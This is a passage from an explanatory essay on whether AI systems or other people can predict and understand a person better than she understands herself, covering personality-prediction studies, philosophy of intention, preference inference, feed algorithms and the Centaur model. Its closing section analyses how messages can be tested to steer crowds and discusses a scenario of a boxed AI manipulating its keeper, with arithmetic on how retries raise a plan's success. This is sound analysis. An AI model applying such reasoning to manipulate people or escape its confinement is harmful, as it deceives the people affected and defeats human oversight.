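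In each case, accuracy meant agreement with the volunteer's description of himself. A little arithmetic shows how much this leaves open. Suppose self-ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with people's true traits, and the model's ratings have a correlation of 0.8. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of ratings is the product:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

Agreement between a model's ratings and people's self-ratings can't show whether the model knows people better than they know themselves. If the model's ratings correlate at 0.8 with people's true traits, the self-ratings correlate at 0.7, and their errors are unrelated, the two sets of ratings will correlate at 0.56, the product of those figures. The result is the same if the self-ratings are the more accurate ones. A judge who knew everyone's traits exactly would correlate at only 0.7 with the less accurate self-ratings,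 while one who reproduced all of people's mistakes about themselves would correlate at 1.

The comparison between the model and the friends is more reliable. Both were scored on how well they agreed with the same self-ratings, so if all the errors are unrelated, whichever agrees more is also closer to the truth. But the researchers trained the model on other volunteers' self-ratings, so it could learn typical mistakes as well as traits. If people who like a certain band tend to overrate their own creativity, the model will overrate it too, and so agree more closely with their self-ratings. The friends had no such training, and a short questionnaire gave them fewer chances to show what they knew.

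*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used people's own words instead of Likes. The researchers gave seven commercial language models, none specially trained for the task, transcripts from more than 160 people in two groups. One group had kept daily video diaries, and the other had spoken aloud whatever came to mind. Each model was asked to answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. The average of the seven models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings better than any single model's did.

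The University of Michigan announced the study by suggesting that AI may understand people "maybe even better than your close family and friends". The university explains later in the announcement that the study did not test this. No friend or relative rated any of the participants. Wright and colleagues compared the models' agreement with self-ratings to the agreement between people and their acquaintances in other studies, whose participants had different acquaintances and often answered different questionnaires. The result is impressive for a few minutes of talk, but the comparison is indirect, and the standard is again what people think of themselves.

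Other researchers have had much less success. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, found no correlation above 0.26 between language models' ratings and self-ratings. The interviews may explain some of the difference, since an interviewer's questions can steer people away from what would reveal most about them. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that models without fine-tuning agreed least with self-ratings and fine-tuned models agreed more. The fine-tuned models could have learned more about personality or about how people like to describe themselves.

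### Tests that don't depend on the person's word

Recorded behaviour is a better standard, because it doesn't rely on what the person or the outsider reports. For *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), Vazire and Mehl asked 79 students to estimate how often they did 20 things, such as talking, watching television and arguing, compared with the average person. The students then wore a small recorder for four days. It switched on for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes, and they couldn't tell when. Assistants listened to about 300 recordings per student and noted what the student was doing. After each student had finished the study, up to three people close to them gave their own estimates of the student's behaviour.

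The students' estimates of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.26 with what they actually did. Estimates by their friends, parents and partners also averaged 0.26, and the figure for a single friend was 0.23. In a separate survey, 61 people expected self-estimates to be more accurate than other people's for every behaviour the researchers asked about except laughing, for which they expected the two to be equally accurate.

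Students were better than the others at estimating how much they argued (0.28 against −0.05), while the others were better at estimating how often the students went to class (0.33 against 0.07). With 20 behaviours, about one difference of this size should appear by chance, and the researchers found three, so no single difference is strong evidence. It is clearer that the two groups had different information, because adding either group's estimates to the other's explained, on average, another 4% of the differences between students.

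These correlations are low partly because four days is a short time and a recorder can't pick up generosity or ambition. Many of the parents lived far away and had to guess what their children did at university. A system with months of data from Nadia's phone would have a longer record and more direct evidence of what she does, so it might easily estimate how often she argues better than she or her mother could. None of the studies discussed here tested whether a machine could do this.

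Later outcomes are another independent standard. Vazire and Mehl describe research on heart patients in which spouses' ratings of the patients' hostility were associated with the amount of calcium in the patients' arteries, while the patients' own ratings were not. In another study, a spouse's confidence that the patient could cope with heart failure helped predict who would survive the next four years, even after accounting for the patient's own confidence.

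Youyou and colleagues also tested how well personality scores predicted outcomes including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's scores predicted these better than friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than people's ratings of their own personalities. This is the strongest part of their study, but it compared the model with people's answers to a personality questionnaire, not with their own predictions of the outcomes. People who take drugs usually know it, and could have said so if the researchers had asked. In Wright's study, the language models' scores also predicted people's stress, social behaviour and mental health diagnoses. According to the University of Michigan, nobody yet knows whether such scores can predict people's future relationships, health or careers better than self-ratings can.

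An independent standard can also favour the machine by mistake. Morris and colleagues treated the weights that their statistical models extracted from people's choices as the true ones, so no participant's account of her weights could have been more accurate than the model's estimate. They could have avoided this by testing how well the reported weights and the extracted weights each predicted choices that weren't used to fit the model. If Nadia's account of what she wants in a flat predicts her next ten choices better than a model trained on her last hundred, she knows something about her preferences that the model hasn't captured.

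### Why feeling understood proves little

People who talk to a chatbot often judge it by whether its description of them seems accurate. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer showed that this is a poor test. He gave 39 of his students a personality test, and a week later handed each a sketch supposedly based on their answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated how well it described them at about 4.3 on average. But the sketches were all identical, and Forer had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book. Each student read, for example, that he wanted other people to like him, was critical of himself, and was sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved.

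Most of these statements were true of most of the students, so they weren't simply gullible. Forer's sketch, like the blanket guess that everyone will accept a job offer, may be highly accurate but contains no information about any one person. Later researchers have repeated the result many times, and people tend to accept such a sketch more readily if it is flattering and if they believe somebody wrote it specially for them.

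A harder test would give Nadia five sketches, one about her and four about other people, and ask her to find her own. If they were Forer sketches, all five would be the same, and she would be right one time in five. If people regularly did much better than that, the sketches would have to contain something specific to each person. But the test still relies on people to recognise the truth about themselves. The man who shouts but thinks he is even-tempered might reject the only sketch that mentions his temper, while his colleagues would pick it out at once.

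### Deciding and forecasting

All these comparisons treat a person's statement about her future as a forecast and score it like any other. Some philosophers think this misses what is special about knowing one's own mind. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe contrasted "I am going to be sick" with "I am going to take a walk". Someone who says the first is usually making a prediction, on the evidence of her nausea. Someone who says the second normally says it because she has decided to go, not because she has consulted any evidence.

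Anscombe illustrated the difference between a statement of intention and a forecast with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. The statement of intention is like the list, and the forecast is like the detective's notes. If butter is on the list and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the notes.

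Richard Moran develops this idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When Nadia asks herself whether she will take the job, she thinks about the salary, the new city and her mother. She doesn't study her own record, as an observer would, because she normally settles what she will do by working out what to do. Suppose she reads that a system gives her a 90% chance of accepting, believes it, and concludes that she is apparently going. She may have learned something true, but she still hasn't made up her mind. Moran thinks that a person who could learn about her attitudes and actions only in this way would be estranged from them, even if she were never wrong. On this view, a system may predict Nadia's choice better than she can, but she is trying to make the choice rather than predict it.

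One objection is that people break their resolutions. If a student says "I'll buy a daffodil" and doesn't, the statement was false, whether it began as a decision or as a forecast. Only about half of such statements come true, and anyone relying on this one would have done better to know that. Similarly, in Zhang's games with AI agents, students who announced a choice followed through only 40% of the time, though some were bluffing. Moran accepts that both points of view are necessary. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop and then finds himself near the table. The gambler's resolution doesn't settle what he will do, so he has to decide again, but he would be foolish to forget how often he has given in before.

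Berislav Marušić examines the hardest version of this conflict in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). Suppose a man promises his wife he will give up smoking, and knows that nine in ten people like him who try will fail. If he believes he will probably fail, his promise seems insincere, but if he believes he will succeed, he seems to be ignoring the evidence. He could promise only to try, but she asked him to promise to quit.

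Marušić argues that the man may rationally believe he will stop, because stopping is up to him. He can consider his reasons to stop and, if they are good enough, decide to stop and believe that he will. An observer can't make that decision for him, so she has to go by the evidence. The two can therefore have the same statistics, disagree about what will happen, and both be reasonable.

This explains how someone can sincerely promise to do something difficult, but it doesn't make the smoker a better forecaster. If 100 such smokers all believe they will stop and ten do, 90 of them are wrong, and an observer who gave each a 10% chance was perfectly calibrated. Marušić still thinks the evidence matters to the smoker, who should use it to judge how difficult stopping will be, and so whether to promise and what help he needs.

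People often fail to use evidence even for that. Dunning describes an experiment with a service that gave people savings tips and monitored their spending. Participants expected it to help others but to do almost nothing for them, because they thought their own determination was what mattered. Those randomly assigned to the service were about 11% more likely to keep to their budgets. A system that honestly told the smoker his chance was 10% could help him while leaving the decision to him, provided he treated the figure as a reason to buy nicotine patches and not as an excuse.

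Asking people to predict their own behaviour may change it, because a prediction can also be a decision. In a 1980 study by the psychologist Steven Sherman, callers asked people whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. Nearly half said yes. When the charity asked for help a few days later, about 31% of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not. The predictions were too optimistic, but making them seems to have led some people to volunteer. Later experiments have mostly found much smaller effects.

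A researcher who wants to compare Nadia's forecast with a system's has the same problem. If he asks her on the first day, before she has made up her mind, she can only guess, or decide on the spot because he asked. If he waits until she has given notice on her flat, her forecast will be very hard to beat, but mainly because she is already carrying out a plan. The most informative time to ask is in between. He would also need a second group of people with job offers whom he never asks, to find out how much being asked changes people's decisions.

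## Predicting a person and understanding a person

Even if a system forecast Nadia's decision better than she did, it might not understand her. The word "understand" covers at least three abilities:

- prediction, or knowing what she will do if circumstances stay as they were in the data;
- causal knowledge, or knowing what she would do if somebody changed the circumstances;
- a grasp of her reasons, or knowing what counts for and against an action in her eyes, and what things mean to her.

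An employer can use the rule that people who leave an offer unanswered for four days nearly always refuse to predict who will turn it down, without knowing why. If candidates had a month to answer instead of a week, many who meant to accept would also take more than four days, and the rule would fail. Pressing Nadia for an answer on the third day wouldn't make her accept, because her silence is a sign of her decision, not its cause.

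An employer could learn about causes through experiments. Suppose it randomly varies the terms of thousands of job offers. Among candidates like Nadia, a higher salary raises the acceptance rate from 20% to 25%, while permission to work from home raises it to 60%. The employer now knows how each change affects acceptance, but it may not know why working from home matters so much.

Nadia's oldest friend knows that it would let her stay with her mother, so he can also make guesses about offers that the employer never tested. Paying for a good carer might work just as well, and a bonus for accepting quickly might offend her, because she would see it as payment for leaving her mother. He could be wrong about either, and he still can't predict what she will do about the original offer.

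### Dennett's Martians

In his essay "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians of vastly superior intelligence arriving on Earth. Like Laplace's intelligence, they can predict everything people do from physics alone, so they never need to think of people as having beliefs or desires. Chaos and quantum chance would probably prevent real Martians from doing this, but Dennett wanted to know what they would still miss if they could.

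Dennett imagined Martians watching a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors. They can predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements and sounds, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett argued that Martians who didn't see that all of these are ways of ordering the shares would be missing a real pattern in the world.

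He also described a contest between a Martian and a human. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, asks her husband whether he is bringing the boss home to dinner, and tells him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only after an enormous calculation. The human's success looks like magic to him.

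The human used what Dennett called the intentional stance. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* explains that someone who takes this stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett concluded that beliefs and desires are objective patterns, although only someone who takes the stance can see them. He also thought that if the stance predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in detail, that thing has beliefs in the full sense.

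Many philosophers reject this last claim because they think having beliefs depends on what goes on inside a system. In 1981, Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in an hour's conversation. The intentional stance would work well on it, but Block thought the machine had no intelligence because it only looks up answers. Dennett thought storing replies in this way was impossible in practice because the number of situations grows explosively. He concluded that anything that really behaved so well would need some way of representing the world.

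Block's machine is a good reason not to infer how something works from how well it answers. It doesn't justify the Martians in overlooking people's beliefs, though, because people do have them. Current language models are almost the opposite of the Martians, since they have no information about the particles in Nadia's brain but a great deal about how people explain their actions.

### Understanding an author better than he understood himself

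The idea that an outsider might understand someone better than they understand themselves is much older than computers. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant discussed what Plato had meant by an "idea" and remarked that readers often understand an author better than the author understood himself. Kant explained that an author who has not defined a concept precisely enough may sometimes speak, or even think, against his own intention. A reader who compares all the passages can notice the conflict and work out which version fits the author's purpose.

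Friedrich Schleiermacher, a German theologian who developed a general theory of interpretation, turned this remark into a rule in his early nineteenth-century lectures, saying that an interpreter should understand a text first as well as its author did, and then better. Readers can't look into the author's mind, so they have to become aware of many things the author did without noticing, such as following the conventions of his language. For example, English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives, while a foreigner who has studied English often can. Schleiermacher added that authors can also notice such things if they become readers of their own work.

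For both Kant and Schleiermacher, understanding an author "better" meant understanding more clearly and explicitly. Neither suggested that a good reader could predict the author's next book. Schleiermacher also required the reader to grasp what the author meant before trying to improve on it. A system that predicts what Nadia will do from the timing of her messages has not done this.

Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that later readers understand a text differently, not better, because they bring the questions of their own time to it. This is plausible for the meaning of a great poem, but less so when a reader can point to a contradiction or a rule of grammar in the text that the author missed.

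A system that had read ten years of Nadia's messages might point out that she has described every move she ever considered as an escape. If she checked the messages and found this was true, the system would have understood her better than she understood herself, in Schleiermacher's sense, even if it could not predict whether she would take the job. The messages would be better evidence than her agreement, because people also agree with the descriptions of themselves in horoscopes.

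### Cake or fruit

Someone reading Nadia's messages assumes she usually means what she writes. Without such an assumption, even complete knowledge of her behaviour would not reveal what she wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

One model describes a person as a reward function, R, combined with a planner, p. The reward function gives each possible action a number for how much she wants it. The planner turns those wants into actions, and contains all her good sense and all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R), the result of applying the planner to the reward function. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both p and R from it.

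Suppose Nadia takes cake when she could have had fruit. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Value of cake to her | Value of fruit to her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes what she wants most | 1 | 0 | cake |
| Perverse: takes what she wants least | −1 | 0 | cake |
| Fixed habit: takes cake whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | cake |

Someone who wanted to please her would bring cake if the rational explanation is true and fruit if the perverse one is true. If she acts from pure habit and wants nothing, it doesn't matter what they bring.

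Watching her for longer doesn't help. If she takes fruit at breakfast, the rational planner wants fruit at breakfast, the perverse planner wants cake then, and the habit now includes fruit at breakfast. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. He can still give the value 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and conclude that she is perfectly rational. He can also reverse all the values and conclude that she always chooses what she wants least. Any set of wants is compatible with her behaviour, because a planner could ignore the wants and do what she does.

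When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Nadia's behaviour is a million bits long. Any planner and set of wants that fit her also produce that behaviour, so describing them can't take much less than a million bits. The fixed habit adds only a few instructions to that program, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The perverse explanation is hardly longer than the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs. Simplicity therefore can't show whether Nadia loves cake or hates it and always chooses badly.

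Most people would instead say that Nadia likes cake, wants to be healthy, and gives in too easily when cake is in front of her. This explanation has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the fixed-habit explanation, so a preference for simplicity counts against it. They support this informally by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements.

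This is the weakest part of their argument. An explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest one available. If Nadia's brain produces her behaviour from a liking for cake and a weak will, the shortest program might have to describe both. The argument may also imply that simplicity can't help physicists, since they could "explain" everything with a single law that lists every event in history. Yet simplicity has helped them find much better laws. But the problem of the minus signs remains, because reversing the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of an explanation, however long the rest of it is.

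Observers therefore need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. An obvious one is that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite, which rules out the perverse planner. Another is that regrets are usually sincere. If Nadia says she wishes she had taken the fruit, this assumption makes her remark evidence of a mistake. Without it, her remark is consistent with all three planners. Since people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions, which they can't have learned from observation alone.

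Wrong assumptions about how wants produce behaviour can lead an observer to false conclusions about what someone wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the most common mathematical models of this relationship and works out how far real behaviour can depart from each one before an observer who relies on it gets those wants wrong.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She matches his bet. She may want his money and expect to win because few hands could beat hers. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems so sure of himself. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell which by reading the code. A program that wants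 the money would estimate its chance of winning from the cards and bet if that chance was above 50%. A program that wants to flatter Bob would estimate the chance from his behaviour and bet if it was below 50%.

The observer would still need to know that the number labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning. Brains have no labels, so even a complete recording of Alice's brain would need interpretation. But the recording could narrow down the possibilities a great deal, which no amount of further watching alone could do.

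*Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up essay, argues that a person's preferences are not a fact about the world, only an interpretation that people find natural. On this view, a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly, decide that they are fully rational, and not be wrong. The proof shows only that behaviour doesn't settle what a person's preferences are. The two poker programs behave identically in that hand, but it seems to be a fact that only one of them is trying to win.

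The result also matters less for systems that learn from human writing than for one that has only recordings of behaviour. Novels, letters and complaints contain many judgements about what people want and when they are making mistakes. A language model would therefore probably give the ordinary explanation of why Nadia ate the cake. It would be relying on human assumptions, and where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, greater intelligence wouldn't settle whose assumptions it should use.

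### Clicks and wishes

Companies face this problem whenever they try to infer what customers want from their behaviour. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) compare them to a submarine commander, who can't see outside and has only the echoes of sound waves. Sonar can turn the echoes into distances because physicists know how sound travels through water. Inferring a state of mind from behaviour likewise requires knowing how states of mind produce behaviour.

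Their example is an imaginary "smart pantry" that is supposed to learn its owner's preferences from what he eats. He loves Doritos but can't stop once he has opened a bag, so he has always bought just a few small ones. The pantry detects how quickly he finishes them and orders larger bags, then more of them. Its predictions of what he will eat may be excellent, but he ends up eating far more than he wants to. More data of the same kind would improve the predictions without revealing that the pantry has mistaken what he eats for what he wants. Because his weakness is a predictable bias, it helps the pantry forecast his behaviour while making its conclusions about his wishes less accurate.

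Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe an audit of Facebook. Its feed ranked posts by how likely users were to engage with them, and it ranked posts by friends from other groups lower. White Americans had to scroll further to see posts by Black friends, as did Black Americans to see posts by White friends. In India, the feed ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content. When asked which posts they wanted to see, users valued both groups' posts about equally.

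Kleinberg and Mullainathan favour the explanation that people scroll through posts almost automatically, and so reveal biases they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Facebook's suggestions of new friends, which people think harder about, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure also seemed to make choices more biased. This is good evidence that haste matters. It is less clear that the survey answers reveal what users really want, since some users may have given the answer that sounded better. Kleinberg and Mullainathan define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. That is reasonable, but it is a normative assumption, like those in the cake example, and the data can't prove it.

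Clicks are some evidence of what people want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected with those users would have seen in a feed sorted by time of posting. Users rated the selected tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the selected political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the time-sorted feed. The algorithm's selections seem to have differed from what users wanted mainly where the content provokes people.

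A company may not notice such a mistake for a long time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a mathematical model of users whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences. Changes to a platform can steadily increase the time these users spend on it while making them less happy, until they suddenly quit. Until then, the company sees only improvement in its data.

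Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing quick actions with slower ones. If people click on a kind of article but rarely finish it, the clicks probably overstate how much they like it. A company can also ask a small sample of users what they want, learn how their answers relate to their behaviour, and use that to infer what everyone else wants. Partial success is still useful. Search engines, for instance, improved when their designers allowed for people's tendency to click whatever is at the top of the list.

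*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using algorithms as "thought partners" that help people work out what they want for themselves. That may suit Nadia better than any inference from her past behaviour, because she may not yet have a settled preference to infer.

### Centaur

Psychologists have the same difficulty with mental processes as companies have with wishes, and it is central to a dispute about Centaur, a language model trained on psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They turned 160 experiments, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, into a text collection called Psych-101. They then trained Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, to predict each choice from the instructions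 and the person's earlier choices. The training left the original numbers unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total.

Binz and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice each person made. Converting the average scores back into probabilities gives these typical values:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
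|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Gambling task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | none available |

For the new story, the experimenters had replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Among the familiar experiments that had a specialised model, Centaur beat that model in all but one. These are successes at predicting people in new settings, though some are stronger than others. The logic questions came from an American law school admission test. If they had the usual five options, giving each option an equal chance would have scored 20%, slightly better than Centaur.

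The comparison with specialised models also somewhat favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model had to use one set of values for everybody. For the three-option task, those values came from an experiment with only two options.

### Whether Centaur models the mind

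Namazova and colleagues' main criticism is that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving as that person would. Suppose a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The left one pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and then the right one does. She plays left 55 times, notices the change, and plays right 45 times. A rule that always predicts she will repeat her last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after her first. But if the same rule has to play the game, it never switches machines. The rule doesn't explain why she switched, and it recovered from its only mistake because each prediction was based on her actual previous choice.

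When Namazova and colleagues made Centaur play such a game by itself, it adapted to the change less than ordinary Llama did, although it was better at predicting the next choice. In some runs it never switched. Centaur was supposed to resemble a simple learning program in this test, so the test didn't compare it directly with people, but two others did. In one, people try unfamiliar options more often when they have many choices left in which to use what they learn, but Centaur did not show this effect. In the other, players have to discover a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur, which had not been trained on this task, made many more mistakes than people.

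Binz and colleagues had run a similar check and reached a more favourable conclusion. When Centaur played the same exploration game by itself, it earned about as much as people (an average of 54.1 against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, and a model can match people's average winnings without exploring at the same moments. The disagreement leaves Centaur's causal knowledge in doubt even on a task it was trained on.

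Other critics argue that even accurate predictions would not make Centaur a model of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call it a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a theory of memory has to rule some things out, such as people remembering long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict that pattern just as easily as the real one if trained on suitable data. Its success therefore reveals little about why human memory works as it does.

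Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They accuse Centaur's supporters of an "ascription fallacy", the assumption that a system that produces the same answers as people must produce them in the same way. Aeroplanes fly, but studying one would not show how birds flap their wings. The researchers also tested other language models on a task that Binz and colleagues had used as evidence for Centaur. Some of these models predicted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, although they had been given only information about how the task worked and no special training on it.

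The same criticism applies to the evidence from brain scans. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, but Da Pelo and colleagues found high agreement in models without Centaur's training. The agreement may arise simply because the model and the person are doing the same task.

There are also direct signs that Centaur works differently from a person. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. But they used a separate statistical formula to convert that uncertainty into response times, so this doesn't show that Centaur shares human limits on speed.

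The *Nature* paper already partly answers these objections. It calls a model that predicts behaviour a step towards a theory of the mind, and leaves the theory itself to future research. Orr and colleagues acknowledge that this is more modest than the first version, which presented Centaur as a unified model of cognition. Binz and colleagues also show how Centaur could help psychologists build a theory. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 read the data and suggested that people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie.

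This rule explained the choices better than the theories in the original study, but much less well than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, in which people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers changed the rule so that people always weigh both the number of positive ratings and the quality of the experts. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the rule's score fell from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

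This is a convincing use of Centaur. Like the lookup table in the lottery study, it showed how much of people's behaviour a theory had still to explain, but the explanation came from a rule that people can read and test on new products. Even the critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that the Psych-101 data are valuable. But the example does not answer the objection that Centaur may reach its predictions in quite a different way from people.

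### The same choices for different reasons

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested whether language models that make the same choices as people also weigh considerations the same way. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, they asked 12 models to choose between a cheaper version and a better version of everyday products. They described the purchase sometimes as a treat and sometimes as a routine replacement. Earlier research found that people in the mood for a treat focus more on quality and less on price, so they buy the better product more often.

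All 12 models also chose the better product more often when it was a treat. Sun and colleagues then varied price and quality slightly to measure how much each affected the choice, which they could do for ten of the models. The model gave more weight to quality and less to price for treats, as the theory predicts for people, in only 26% of the combinations of model and wording. In 62%, only one of the weights moved in the predicted direction, and in 12% neither did.

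A model can make the same choices as a person while using different weights. Suppose the better of two jars of jam is 3 points higher in quality and costs 4 more. On an ordinary day, a shopper gives quality and price a weight of 1 each. The better jar's advantage is 3 − 4 = −1, so she buys the cheaper one. When she wants a treat, she doubles the weight on quality and halves the weight on price. The advantage becomes 6 − 2 = 4, and she buys the better jar. Now suppose a model keeps both weights at 1 but adds 5 points to the better jar whenever the word "treat" appears. It gets −1 on the ordinary day and 3 − 4 + 5 = 4 when she wants a treat, so its choices match hers on both occasions.

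If the price difference then rises to 10, the shopper's result is 6 − 5 = 1, and she still buys the better jar. The model's result is 3 − 10 + 5 = −2, so it wrongly predicts that she will buy the cheaper one. Someone who had tested the model only at the old prices would not have found this error.

Simulated people can have a similar weakness. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) compared real people's answers to 17 sets of questions with six language models' simulations of those people. The models were 68–72% accurate, but they reproduced only 5 to 11 of the 16 biases the real people showed. For example, people's estimates of how many African countries there are depend on whether the experimenter first mentions a high or a low number. Several models gave the correct answer, 54, almost every time. The models' overall accuracy gave little indication that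 they would miss the effect of changing the question.

Sun and colleagues did not test their own questions on people, so their comparison relies on earlier experiments and one theory of how people choose. If that theory is wrong, the models might be more like people than they seem. Their more general conclusion, which doesn't depend on the theory, is that matching choices alone are not evidence that a model and a person choose in the same way. Even when the models' choices changed between treats and routine purchases as people's did, that was not enough to show it.

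## Forecasting people and steering them

A shop that set its prices with the model in the jam example would charge too little for the better jar, so good predictions don't guarantee successful steering. It is tempting to go further and conclude that people are safe from manipulation as long as they are hard to predict:

1. To manipulate a person reliably, somebody needs an accurate forecast of how that person will react.
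2. Accurate forecasts of individuals are impossible.
3. So nobody can manipulate people reliably.

Heninger and Johnson claim more cautiously that unpredictability might make precise, long-term control harder. The second premise is too broad, since anyone can forecast that Nadia will go to work on Monday. But the argument would fail even if nobody could forecast what any individual would do, because the first premise is false. The recruiter who tripled Nadia's salary offer only had to know that tripling an offer would persuade most people.

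### Moving a crowd

Suppose 100,000 people each have a 50% chance of choosing A over B, and a message raises that chance to 53%. Predicting any one person's choice is still almost a coin toss, since the best guess, A, will be wrong 47% of the time, and even afterwards nobody could say which people the message won over. But about 3,000 more people will choose A, and the standard deviation of the total is only √(100,000 × 0.53 × 0.47), or about 158, so the total will be between roughly 52,700 and 53,300 in 95% of cases. If A and B are candidates in an election that would otherwise be tied, A will win by about 6,000 votes.

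The sender doesn't need a theory of these people either. He can show the message to 4,400 people picked at random, show nothing to another 4,400, and compare their choices. If the message really adds three points, he has about an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. He can test several messages this way and send the best one to everybody else.

As with the sales forecast, this works only if people react independently. A newspaper that exposed the campaign could turn the whole crowd against it at once.

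Unpredictable people may even be the easiest to steer. In a common statistical model of choice, a message favouring option A multiplies everyone's odds of choosing A by the same factor. A message that raises a 50% chance to 53% multiplies the odds by about 1.13, which would raise a 95% chance only to about 95.5%. If Nadia's reasons for and against the job are as evenly matched as her oldest friend thinks, he can't predict her decision, but a small push could settle it.

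### Trying again

Someone who wants to steer one particular person can't rely on averages, but he can watch what happens and adjust. AI Impacts describes a kind of story in which an AI steers people without doing this. The AI, confined to a box, says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person he meets in a slightly different tone. This starts a chain of events ending with somebody building tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous, because chaos would make some link in the chain unpredictable.

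Even without chaos, a plan with many steps can easily fail. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan works 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time. But suppose the planner can see when a step has failed and try it once more. Each step then works with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the whole plan works 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time, even though the planner's forecasts are no better than before.

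This improvement depends on three assumptions: the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, the planner notices every failure, and a failed step leaves room for another try. Relaxing them makes a large difference:

| After a failed step | Chance that all 20 steps work |
|---|---|
| No second attempt | 12% |
| A second attempt that works 90% of the time | 82% |
| A second attempt that works 50% of the time, because the target is now suspicious | 36% |
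| A second attempt that works 90% of the time, but the planner notices only half of the failures | 32% |

AI Impacts accepts that feedback can give some control over a chaotic system. People can influence the weather by seeding clouds, for example, but they have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grow. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay infers that if an AI had to keep correcting someone's course, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear the person's mind of its influence.

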